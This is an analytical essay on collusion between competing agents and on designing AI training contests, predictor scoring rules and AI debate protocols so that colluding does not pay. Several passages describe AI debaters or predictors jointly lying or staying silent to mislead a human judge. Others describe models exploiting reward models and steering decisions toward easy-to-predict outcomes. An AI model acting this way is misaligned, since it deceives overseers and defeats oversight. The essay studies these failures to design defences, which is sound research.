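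Chen's solution is to keep the favouritism secret. The employer picks the favoured worker at random and tells only one of the two workers who it is. An informed worker who is not the favourite could claim to be, to justify a larger share of the prize. When the prize is large enough, any agreement to shirk that satisfies a true favourite would also reward a false claim, so the agreement fails when the informed worker is the favourite.

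This only partly overturns Ishiguro's theorem. Both workers work when the informed worker is the favourite, and both shirk otherwise. The employer can make the first case more likely, but the prize needed grows without limit as that probability approaches 100%. The scheme also works only if the informed worker cannot prove who the favourite is. An AI agent could prove it easily if it can show its partner the organiser's message.

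### Fruit pickers

*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) studied relative pay on a British fruit farm. At first the farm paid each picker according to how much they picked compared with the average in their field. Picking faster raised the average and so reduced everyone else's pay. Partway through the season, the farm switched to piece rates, a fixed amount per kilogram. The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates.

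Part of the explanation is that pickers took account of the harm their effort did to others, and they held back more when working next to friends. But they held back only when they could see each other. Relative pay did not reduce output on a crop that grew too tall for pickers to see one another, so simple kindness doesn't explain the restraint. This suggests that pickers cooperated because others could notice and respond if they didn't. Approval and the threat of retaliation can serve the same purpose as a side payment, so pickers could restrain one another without money changing hands.

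Goizueta Business School's *Tournament strategies* describes two experiments by Hannan, Towry and Zhang in which letting workers monitor each other could make them either collude or compete harder. An organiser who hides agents' work from each other therefore makes an agreement to collude harder to enforce, but might also remove a reason for the agents to compete hard.

### Using what colluders hide from each other

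The impossibility results apply most directly to colluders who know each other's preferences and trust each other. Real colluders often lack that knowledge, and they may lie to each other for a larger share. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort included these problems in a general theory of collusion. In 1997 they found that an organiser facing two agents can prevent collusion at no cost if the agents' private information is independent, and in 2000 that prevention has a cost if the information is correlated.

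Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, extended the costless result to many more settings, including those with at least three agents whose information is correlated. They illustrated the method with a buyer and two suppliers whose costs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder supplies the good and receives the higher bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, one bids 1, so the buyer pays 1.

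In Che and Kim's auction, the buyer instead pays a fixed 2/3 to the *losing* bidder, who must pay the winner's bid to the winner for supplying the good. A supplier with cost *c* then does best to bid ½ + *c*/3. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The cheaper supplier receives 0.6 and profits by 0.3, and the other keeps about 0.07. Together they always receive 2/3 and pay the cost of whichever one supplies the good. Without collusion, the cheaper one already supplies it, so colluding can't raise their combined profit.

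*Auction design in the presence of collusion* (2008) points out that a cartel behaves like a single agent, choosing whichever bids produce a given allocation at the lowest total payment. Che and Kim prevent this by making the total the same for every set of bids. In their general method, the organiser receives a fixed amount and the cartel keeps whatever value remains. Once the agents have agreed to take part, the organiser gets that amount whatever they do.

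The agents have to agree to enter the auction before they can collude in it, and inspecting each other first could make them refuse. If the suppliers' costs are 0.8 and 0.9, they lose at least 0.13 between them by entering. Each still enters if it knows only its own cost, because its rival's cost is probably lower and it would then make a profit as the losing bidder. But if they can inspect each other first, at least one will refuse, and no side payment can make entering worthwhile for both. This happens whenever both costs are above 2/3, or one time in nine. To be sure of getting the good, the buyer would have to offer 1, which is what a cartel charges in the ordinary auction.

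Other methods depend even more directly on private information. Schummer describes work by Jacques Crémer on pairs who don't know each other's preferences. Such a pair must agree in advance when one will pay the other to lie. Under some Groves mechanisms, every such agreement gives someone a reason to cheat. For example, someone who was going to vote against a project anyway can pretend to support it and collect a bribe for changing sides. Schummer concludes that whether bribery can be prevented depends roughly on whether colluders know each other's preferences.

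AI agents may often be able to verify each other's private information, which would make collusion easier. A person can't prove what an item is worth to them, but an agent might be able to share its instructions or code, and two agents built on the same model might predict each other well. In Zeng and Rudzicz's bluffing game, the secret channel showed partners each other's actual cards, so neither could lie about them. Readable code can also let an agent show that it is programmed to pay, so its partner doesn't have to trust a promise. An agent that can only describe itself in words can still lie, so an organiser who prevents agents from proving anything to each other keeps some of the protection against collusion.

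Another limitation of Che and Kim's method for AI contests is that the organiser must be able to work out what each outcome is worth in order to sell the remaining value to the agents. A buyer knows what the good is worth, but a developer usually asks two models to debate a question because it doesn't know which answer is right.

### What AI agents could pay each other with

A side payment between AI agents can be money or anything else one agent can give that raises the other's payoff or serves its goals.

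| Possible payment | When agents can use it | How an organiser could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Money or computing credit | Agents control their own budgets | Approve every transfer |
| Points or resources in a game | The rules allow gifts or trades | Ban transfers, or leave them out of the score |
| A lost match or an approval later | The same agents meet again | Hide identities, change partners and erase memories |
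| Information or help with another task | Agents also work together elsewhere | Keep those agents out of the same contest |

Favours are the hardest of these to block because they look like ordinary play. Sumo wrestlers, for example, seem to have let opponents win later matches in return for earlier wins.

Making payments inefficient helps in some formats. Schummer's impossibility result holds even if most of each bribe is lost in transfer, because he assumes that some lies barely reduce the liar's payoff. A player who throws a match usually gives up more than that. In the earlier example, where the loser gave up 20 and its opponent gained 40, the bribe works only if at least half of it arrives. Players who value their own prize more than their partner's are harder to bribe for a similar reason.

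During training, a payment influences a model only if it leads to reward that the training program credits to the behaviour being paid for. Suppose a model throws a match today in return for an easy win tomorrow. If the program scores each match separately, the model receives a low reward for losing, and training makes it less likely to throw matches. If the program adds up rewards over a long series against the same opponent, it can reinforce the whole exchange. Scoring matches separately therefore blocks payment by later favours, as long as the two players are separate models.

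## Does a zero-sum payoff remove the gain from colluding?

One way to stop colluders from raising their total payoff is to fix that total. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, which needn't be zero. In chess, for example, the players share one point. With two players, a fixed total completely removes the gain from colluding.

### Two players and a fixed total

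Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the two players' payoffs when they compete, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ their payoffs after any joint deviation. Both pairs add up to the same total, so

(*v*₁ − *u*₁) + (*v*₂ − *u*₂) = 0.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses, so they can't both gain by colluding. This is also true on average if they randomise or toss a shared coin. Side payments don't help, because the colluders still have no more to divide. Repeating the game doesn't help either, provided each round carries the same weight for both players.

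*SPIRAL* (2025) trains a language model on two-player zero-sum games. The model plays both sides, and each game ends with a reward of 1, 0 or −1 for one side and the negative of that for the other.

Colluding in a zero-sum game gains the players nothing, but it may not hurt them either. Two equal players who agree to play lazily and draw get the same payoff they would expect from competing hard. The agreement is unstable, because either player can win by trying while the other is idle. But if careful play is penalized, for example by deducting 0.1 for long reasoning, a quick draw saves each player 0.1 and the total payoff is no longer fixed. The Soviet chess players' draws saved effort in the same way.

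Self-play can also start to end in draws without collusion, as in noughts and crosses once both sides play well. The model then stops learning. *GameSmith* (2026), which generates new games for self-play, therefore keeps a game only if at least a quarter of trial matches between two simple programs produce a winner.

Organisers who want this protection have little choice but to use zero-sum payoffs. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou considered two-player games in which no joint change of strategy, random or not, helps one player without hurting the other. They proved that every such game is a zero-sum game in which one player's payoffs may have been rescaled. *Zero sum is a misnomer* describes these as games whose outcomes, plotted with one player's payoff on each axis, all lie on one downward-sloping line.

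If players can pay each other, the slope of the line relating their payoffs matters. Suppose winning rather than losing is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. Their interests are opposed, but B can pay A 2 to lose, and both are better off than if A had won. Only a slope of −1, where one player loses whatever the other gains, removes the gain from bribery.

### Adding a third player

Even when the total payoff is fixed, two players can gain by colluding against a third, as the three-coin game in the first section showed. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, with observing that a third player makes coalitions possible. The rules of the three-coin game favoured one player, but two players can also gain at the third's expense when the rules treat everyone alike.

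*Resolving game theoretical dilemmas with quantum states* (2023) describes a game in which three players each choose +1 or −1. If one player chooses differently from the other two, that player pays each of them one unit.

| Choices | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A differs | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| B differs | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| C differs | 1 | 1 | −2 |

If all three choose by tossing their own coins, each averages 0. But if B and C secretly follow the same coin toss, A differs from them half the time, whatever it does, so A loses an average of 1 per round and B and C gain ½ each.

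B and C need the secret shared coin to gain from colluding. If they always chose +1, A would learn to do the same and lose nothing. If they randomised separately, A could avoid losing on average once it knew their odds. *Sychronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) analyses all symmetric zero-sum games with three players and two choices each. In some, a pair gains only by coordinating its choices, but in others it gains even when its members randomise separately. Preventing players from sharing a random signal therefore removes the gain from colluding in only some of these games.

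An organiser can test whether a symmetric zero-sum game resists collusion by setting one player against all the others acting together. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) proves that the game has a symmetric equilibrium safe from every coalition if and only if the lone player can guarantee an average payoff of at least zero. The game above fails this test because the lone player averages −1.

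In poker, for example, suppose three players have each put 10 chips into the pot, and A and B have told each other their cards. A has the best hand and B has nothing. An honest player with B's cards would fold, but B raises by 40 and A calls. If C also calls, C loses 50 chips. B loses 50 too, but those chips go to A, so the pair gains 50 overall.

Colluders can coordinate without signalling during a hand. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies two players who agree on a plan before playing against a third. Such a team always does at least as well as one whose members randomise separately, and sometimes much better. But the best plan is hard to compute, which gives the victim some protection against weak colluders.

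An organiser with many players can split the contest into separate two-player matches and add up the scores, for example by paying for each win. This works because a player can choose a different strategy for each match. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) studies networks of two-player games in which each player must use the same strategy against all its opponents. In these games, even when all the payoffs add up to zero, a player's equilibrium strategy may not guarantee its equilibrium payoff if the other players change their strategies.

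### When the game is zero-sum but the contest is not

A qualification threshold can make a zero-sum match part of a contest that isn't zero-sum, as it did for West Germany and Austria at the 1982 World Cup.

A bonus from outside can have the same effect. In 2025, James Carroll and Jesse Yaginuma were the last two players in a World Series of Poker (WSOP) tournament with almost 12,000 entrants. A rival promotion, ClubWPT Gold, had offered certain players an extra $1 million if they won. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Did players collude at WSOP final table to collect $1M bonus?* (2025) reported that Yaginuma was the only player at the final table eligible for it.

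| Winner | Carroll receives | Yaginuma receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll | $1,255,180 | $1,012,320 | $2,267,500 |
| Yaginuma | $1,012,320 | $2,255,180 | $3,267,500 |

Each player would still rather win than lose. But coming second instead of first would cost Carroll $242,860, while coming first would be worth $1,242,860 to Yaginuma. If Yaginuma paid Carroll any amount between those two to lose, both would be better off.

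Carroll started the final duel with nine times as many chips as Yaginuma and lost. Viewers suspected he had lost on purpose, though Yaginuma said he and Carroll had made no deal before the duel. The WSOP declared no winner and split the remaining prize money between the two players (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *WSOP nullifies result of ‘Millionaire Maker’ event after investigation*, 2025). ClubWPT Gold paid the bonus anyway.

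Under a World Series of Poker rule change for 2026, players who accept result-dependent payments from third parties forfeit their prize money. Card Player's *2026 World Series Of Poker Rule Change Seeks To Eliminate ClubWPT Gold* (2026) notes that the rule also bans the common practice of betting on who will win a title, and predicts that those bets will continue in private. The rule can make the total payoff constant again only if the organiser finds out about the payments.

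In AI training, the organiser controls the rewards but can accidentally stop them from summing to zero. Suppose a training program takes the scores from a zero-sum game and limits losses to 1 point but leaves wins unlimited. If two players take turns beating each other by 5 points, each earns 5 − 1 = 4 over two games, instead of 0. Players with different discount factors can also both gain from a trade in which the impatient player wins now and the patient one wins later.

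OpenAI (2018) faced a similar problem when it trained OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, to play the video game Dota 2. Only one team can win a game of Dota, but an earlier version had learned slowly when rewarded only for winning. So OpenAI also rewarded the networks for things like wealth and kills, which both teams can accumulate. To stop them from finding "positive-sum situations", it subtracted the other team's average reward from each player's reward. If both teams peacefully collect 3 units of reward per player, each player ends up with 0.

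*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI also shrank all rewards except those for winning and losing as a match went on. Players become more powerful during a match, so later events had produced larger rewards and dominated the training. The game stayed zero-sum because both teams' rewards shrank by the same factor at the same time.

A training program can also cancel out the competition. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that plays both roles and has each output scored once per role. If the program pools the two scores before comparing them with the average, a reward of −1 cancels every reward of +1 for the same output, and the model learns nothing from the game.

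### Winning without doing the task well

Two players can't both gain when their scores add up to a fixed total, but those scores can still be a poor measure of what the developer wants. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both writes instructions, as the Challenger, and carries them out, as the Solver. A separate reward model scores each answer. The Solver receives that score, and the Challenger receives the negative of the Solver's average score, which rewards the Challenger for writing hard instructions.

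In some experiments, play eventually degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when this was clearly unhelpful. The Solver could exploit this weakness in the reward model without the Challenger's cooperation.

Kuba and colleagues then added a quality score, *Q*, to both players' rewards. An unchanged copy of the original model awarded up to seven points for things like a clear instruction and a useful answer. Leaving out averaging, with *R* as the reward model's score, the two rewards became

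Solver: *R* + *Q*  Challenger: −*R* + *Q*  total: 2*Q*.

After this change, Kuba and colleagues could continue training effectively indefinitely. But the game was no longer zero-sum, and both players could now gain by raising *Q*, either by doing better work or by exploiting the copy that awarded the points. The quality score helped only slightly on their main test, where the model trained with it beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons and the model trained without it did so in 40.1%.

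Extra rewards do less harm if the players can easily earn them in full every time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker to provoke harmful answers and a defender to avoid giving them. Both also receive a reward for using the right format. Once both always use it, this reward adds the same amount to every game, so the total is constant again. The paper argues that if such rewards are large enough to enforce the rules, the outcome stays close to the equilibrium of the zero-sum game.

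A Challenger can also win in ways that teach the Solver nothing. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently intelligent Challenger has several dominant strategies of this kind. For example, the Challenger might ask for a number that it has chosen in secret. In a debate, both sides might likewise rely on persuasive tricks that the judge can't detect. One side still wins, but the judge may not learn which answer is right.

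### Predictors that compete for accuracy

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) uses zero-sum competition to stop AI predictors from manipulating the decisions that depend on their forecasts. Suppose a company can choose project 1, which has a 50% chance of success, or project 2, which has a 25% chance. The company doesn't know these figures, so it asks a predictor and chooses the project with the better forecast. It then scores the forecast by the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome.

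If the predictor is honest, the company chooses project 1 and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. But project 2 is easier to predict, because it usually fails. If the predictor falsely gives project 1 a 20% chance of success, the company chooses project 2 and the expected score rises to −0.56. The company can't discover the lie because it doesn't try project 1. Hudson cites a proof that no scoring rule treating all outcomes alike can fix this when there is only one predictor and the company always chooses the project with the better forecast.

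Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and score each one relative to the others:

score = own accuracy − average accuracy of the other predictors.

Choosing an easier project now helps all the predictors equally, so the benefit cancels out. The company also has to be optimistic, which means believing the most favourable forecast for each project. Suppose predictors A and B both report honestly on project 2:

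| Forecasts for project 1 | Company chooses | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | Project 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A says 20%, B says 50% | Project 1 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Both say 20% | Project 2 | 0 | 0 |

Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the company chooses the best project and all the predictors are honest about it, and that any symmetric rule with this property must be zero-sum.

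The honest equilibrium is safe from joint deviations too, even with three or more predictors. No forecast has a higher expected accuracy than the truth, so an honest predictor's expected score is never below zero, whatever the others report. Since all the scores add up to zero, the others' expected total can't be positive. The equilibrium therefore passes the poker paper's test, in which one player faces all the others as a bloc.

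But the last row of the table shows that two predictors that tell the same lie score as well as two honest ones. If both slightly prefer project 2 for some reason outside the scoring rule, the lie makes both better off. Either could gain 0.22 by breaking the agreement and telling the truth, which should keep unrelated predictors with only a slight preference from colluding. It may not stop predictors that can bind themselves to the agreement, or copies that make the same choice.

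Joint deviations can even help the company. Suppose it uses the average forecast instead of the most optimistic one, and a hundred predictors all give project 1 a 20% chance. One honest report raises the average only to 20.3%, so no single predictor can correct the mistake. But 99 of them together could correct it and gain at the expense of the last. Hudson shows that averaging therefore works with any number of predictors if groups can deviate together.

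The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one predictor knows nothing and always gives success a 50% chance, its accuracy score is the same whichever project the company chooses. Subtracting that constant from the other predictor's score doesn't remove the other predictor's reason to steer the choice.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without zero-sum training, models became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse at predicting outcomes across all actions, because they steered the user towards actions whose outcomes were easy to predict. Zero-sum training improved overall accuracy and could also remove manipulation that a model had already learned. But each update changed one prediction while holding the other fixed, so the experiments tested manipulation by a single predictor, not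 collusion between two.

### Rewards that couple two agents' actions

Hudson's predictors only report, but AI agents may also act. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers two agents that each choose a number. Both know the correct number, θ, but the human doesn't. The human wants both agents to choose θ, while agent 1 prefers θ + *b*₁ and agent 2 prefers θ + *b*₂. Each agent loses the square of the distance between its choice and its preferred number.

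The human doesn't know the biases *b*₁ and *b*₂, but does know a curve on which they lie, *b*₂ = *f*(*b*₁). The curve passes through zero and slopes downwards, so if one agent wants to go too high, the other wants to go too low. Let *D* = *a*₂ − *a*₁ be the difference between the agents' choices, and let *g* be the inverse of the function *f*(*x*) − *x*. The human then adds these rewards:

*r*₁ = 2η ∫₀^(*D*/η) *g*(*s*) d*s* + *D*²/2

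*r*₂ = −2η ∫₀^(*D*/η) (*g*(*s*) + *s*) d*s* + *D*²/2.

The human sets η, a small positive number that controls how far apart the agents' choices end up. For example, suppose agent 2's bias is always half as large as agent 1's and in the opposite direction, so *f*(*x*) = −*x*/2. With η = 0.1, the rewards become penalties for disagreement:

*r*₁ ≈ −6.17*D*²  *r*₂ ≈ −2.83*D*².

If the biases are +2 and −1, agent 1 chooses θ + 0.15 and agent 2 chooses θ − 0.15. Equal penalties would pull the choices together but leave them too high, because agent 1 has the stronger bias. Agent 1's larger penalty corrects for this. Bergemann and colleagues proved that there is always exactly one equilibrium, and that the human can bring both choices as close to θ as they like by reducing η.

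This guarantee covers only deviations by a single agent. The game isn't zero-sum, and the rewards depend only on the difference between the choices, so the agents can shift both choices by the same amount without affecting their rewards. In the example, if both choose numbers 0.5 higher, agent 1 gains 1.6 and agent 2 loses 1.1. Agent 2 would refuse this without a side payment, but any payment from agent 1 between 1.1 and 1.6 leaves both better off, while the human's loss rises from 0.045 to 0.545.

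It is just as important that the curve is known. Suppose the human expects equal and opposite biases, but both agents want to go 1 too high. Both choose θ + 1, and because their choices agree, neither is penalized. The format then fails without any collusion. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that if the biases can be any pair of numbers, the human cannot design rewards that achieve the best outcome. They leave open what the human should do in that case.

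### A checklist for a whole training run

A developer can use these checks to find out whether a format is zero-sum over a whole training run:

1. Add up everything that affects each player, including bonuses, penalties for long answers, qualification for later rounds and the choice of which models to keep.
2. Use the rewards that actually update the models, after any clipping, rescaling or discounting.
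3. Plot the two players' total rewards for many different runs. The points should lie on a single line with a slope of −1.
4. Train a pair of players to maximise their combined reward. If they beat the supposedly fixed total, they have found a way to collude.
5. If there are more than two players, set one against all the others acting together and see whether it can still get its fair share.
6. List what the players might want besides reward, and check whether two of them could get it by agreeing to lose, draw or give the same wrong answer.

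## Can AI debate be designed so that the debaters gain nothing by colluding?

AI debate is usually a two-player zero-sum game, so the debaters can't raise their combined reward by colluding. But they may be able to mislead the judge without lowering their combined reward, and then the judge's only protection is each debater's incentive to beat the other.

### Why the judge needs a rival who attacks

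*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a debater defending a large change to a program. The rival debater says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the rival disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the rival replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check the version and doesn't need to read the rest of the code.

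This works only if the rival attacks the faulty step. If it disputes a correct step instead, the judge finds that step correct and approves the faulty program.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited computing power answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with modest memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. A judge who reads only one side's proof can handle only the smaller class NP. In an experiment with handwritten digits, two agents competed to convince a classifier that could see only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

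*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) identifies the central assumption of debate, that telling the truth is easier than lying, and asks whether it holds for statements that are hard to check. A second assumption matters more for collusion, namely that a debater able to expose a lie is motivated to do so.

### An agreement to stay silent

Suppose the organiser randomly assigns two debaters opposite answers, one of them false. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. The debater with the true answer can win by exposing the flaw in the other's case. If it stays silent about the flaw, the judge can only guess. The table shows the average payoffs (debater A's first) and how often the judge is right.

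| | B exposes lies | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A exposes lies** | 0, 0 (judge right 100%) | ½, −½ (judge right 75%) |
| **A stays silent** | −½, ½ (judge right 75%) | 0, 0 (judge right 50%) |

If both debaters agree to stay silent, they earn as much as they would by competing, but the judge learns nothing. The agreement is unstable because either debater can gain ½ by breaking it. But neither has a reason to break it if the same owner collects both rewards or the debaters have found some other way to share their wins. Even a slight outside reason to mislead the judge is then enough to make silence worthwhile.

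### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debater may also fail to expose a lie because it can't find it. Suppose one debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time, so the honest debater has to guess which claim is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

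*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a far more powerful liar. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. In the programming example, the first debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

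### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, lets the debaters examine only part of the argument without requiring either to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, answers a yes-or-no question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate goes as follows.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
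2. A trusted program draws "yes" or "no" with that probability. The prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, about right or too high, and divides the claim into subclaims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. The program draws one combination and works out what it implies for the main claim.
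5. The prover gets a reward if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and pays a penalty if the difference is in the other direction.
6. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for it. At the last level, a human judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

The reward in step 5 is

ρ^(−*k*) × *s* × (*z* − *p*).

Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability, and *z* is 1 if the draw or the judge supports the claim and 0 if not. The prover's prediction *s* is +1 for "too low", 0 for "about right" and −1 for "too high". *k* is the number of levels remaining, so the stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level. The estimator always receives the negative of the prover's reward.

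For example, suppose the question is whether most of 12 studies support a drug. Eight do, and the prover answers yes. There is one level of subclaims, with a subclaim for each study, and ρ is 4. The reward in step 2 then has a weight of 1/16, and the later rewards have weights of 1/4 and 1. If the estimator lies by giving "yes" a probability of 0%, it can then either tell the truth about the studies or keep lying.

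| Prover's average reward | Estimator is honest | Lies, then tells the truth | Keeps lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening draw | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison with the subclaims | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Judge's verdict on one study | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Total** | **1/16** | **1/4** | **1/4** |

To keep its lie consistent, the estimator has to deny that most of the studies support the drug, so it must make at least two of the eight supporting studies appear not to. Its best option is to spread the doubt evenly, giving each of the eight a 75% chance of supporting the drug. The prover then picks one and says 75% is too low, and the judge agrees. Either way, the estimator loses 3/16 by lying.

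The same rules protect the estimator against the false claim about the prime number. It can say that exactly one of the 100 ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be that one, which gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and says 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. The estimator therefore doesn't need to find the factor, as long as its probabilities correctly reflect its uncertainty.

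### What the guarantee covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with *d* levels. An honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, provided that it can answer every subclaim and that small doubts about the subclaims can't easily overturn its conclusion. And for every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + a small error.

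A prover that answers 90% of questions correctly can therefore earn only about 90% as much as one that is always right.

These results lead to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the other player gives its best response. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of the questions. The designer chooses ε, and the conditions get stricter as it shrinks. To keep errors below 5% in the example with the 12 studies, the prover must be able to solve its subclaims and find a suitable argument on all but about one question in 1,600.

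A suitable argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a small chance δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρδ of being wrong. An argument that relies on a majority of 12 studies, eight of which support the conclusion, is stable with ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be right is stable only with ρ = 100. With ρ set to 4, an estimator could defeat the 100-step argument by giving each step a 1% chance of being wrong, even if all 100 were true. The honest prover would win only about 0.01 from the judge's check, less than the 1/16 it should have earned. Raising ρ to 100 would protect the prover but cut its guaranteed reward to 1/10,000, a weak signal for training.

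Stability therefore affects which true arguments can win. Unstable false arguments still lose, so the format remains safe but becomes less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check mathematical proofs, because a proof depends on every step, and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the 2026 revision corrects it.

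The estimator may also need a lot of computing power. The bound on its size contains a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. With 12 subclaims, this factor is about 69 billion. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires knowing the correct answers, so a developer has to hope that training finds such an estimator.

### Making honesty the best response to everything

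The estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, so it may stop working when the prover changes. In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which gives a protocol that handles the same class of problems without this weakness. Three of them had also found and fixed the error in prover-estimator debate.

The prover again divides its claim into subclaims, but now says which of them are true. Its opponent, the *challenger*, first checks how easily errors could overturn the conclusion. If they could do so too easily, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it. A human judge checks only the last subclaim.

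The challenger measures sensitivity by giving each subclaim a weight, so that every set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. Suppose the prover claims that eight of the 12 studies support the drug. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so a weight of ½ each is enough and ρ is 4. The challenger then draws one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, so it doesn't need to know which studies are wrong. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims have at least 1 of the total weight of 4, which gives the challenger at least a 1/4 chance of drawing one.

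If the prover instead claimed that only seven studies supported the drug, one error would overturn the majority. The sensitivity would be 7, which is above the limit of 4, so the prover would lose even if the claim were true.

Once the challenger draws a false subclaim, the prover must defend a falsehood at the next level, and the same reasoning applies. With *d* levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least ρ^(−*d*). With three levels and ρ = 4, that guarantees only a 1/64 chance. To have a 99% chance of catching the lie, the organiser needs to run the debate about 293 times and reject the answer if the prover loses even once. This still takes far fewer human judgments than checking all 1,728 claims at the bottom of the tree. Li and colleagues proved that the number of judgments can't grow more slowly than ρ^*d* in any protocol where the only way to learn how the judge decides is to ask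 the judge questions.

An honest prover with a suitable argument always wins, whatever the challenger does. If the prover lies, a challenger that follows the rules almost always wins the series, whatever the prover does. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both. For the challenger, this claim applies to the whole series, because in a single debate a challenger that knew which study was wrong would do better to choose it than to draw at random. The guarantee covers each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average.

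### If the two debaters coordinate

Neither guarantee covers two debaters who change their strategies together. In prover-estimator debate, suppose the correct answer is no, but the prover says yes and the estimator gives "yes" a probability of 100%. The prover then calls every estimate "about right", so no further rewards or penalties follow. With one level of subclaims and ρ = 4, the payoffs are:

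| Correct answer | Prover says | Estimator | Prover receives | Estimator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest | 1/16 | −1/16 |
| No | Yes | Honest | 0 at most | 0 at least |
| No | Yes | Agrees with the lie | 1/16 | −1/16 |

The colluders earn exactly what two honest debaters would earn on a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average reward to judge whether training has succeeded, but collusion defeats this too, because the check works only if the estimator is really trying to win.

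The estimator could gain 1/16 by exposing the lie, so collusion is not its best response. But the estimator already loses when the prover tells the truth, so the prover doesn't need to offer it more than it would get from honest debate. The estimator only needs a reason to accept the same loss when the prover lies. An owner who pools both rewards has no financial reason to prefer honest debate or collusion, so any interest in the false answer is enough to make the owner favor collusion.

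The same collusion is possible in Li and colleagues' protocol if the challenger is an AI agent that chooses the subclaims itself. When the prover lies about the studies, the challenger can always pick a study that does support the drug. The chance of catching the lie then falls from 1/4 to zero, and repeating the debate doesn't raise it.

The organiser can prevent collusion by taking the choice of subclaims away from the challenger. For a rule as simple as a majority vote, an ordinary program can calculate the sensitivity and draw the subclaims with its own random numbers. The proof then holds for every possible prover, and there is no second debater to collude with. A person or a reliable program still has to confirm that the subclaims support the conclusion. The estimator in prover-estimator debate is harder to replace, because it must know roughly as much as the prover to make good estimates.

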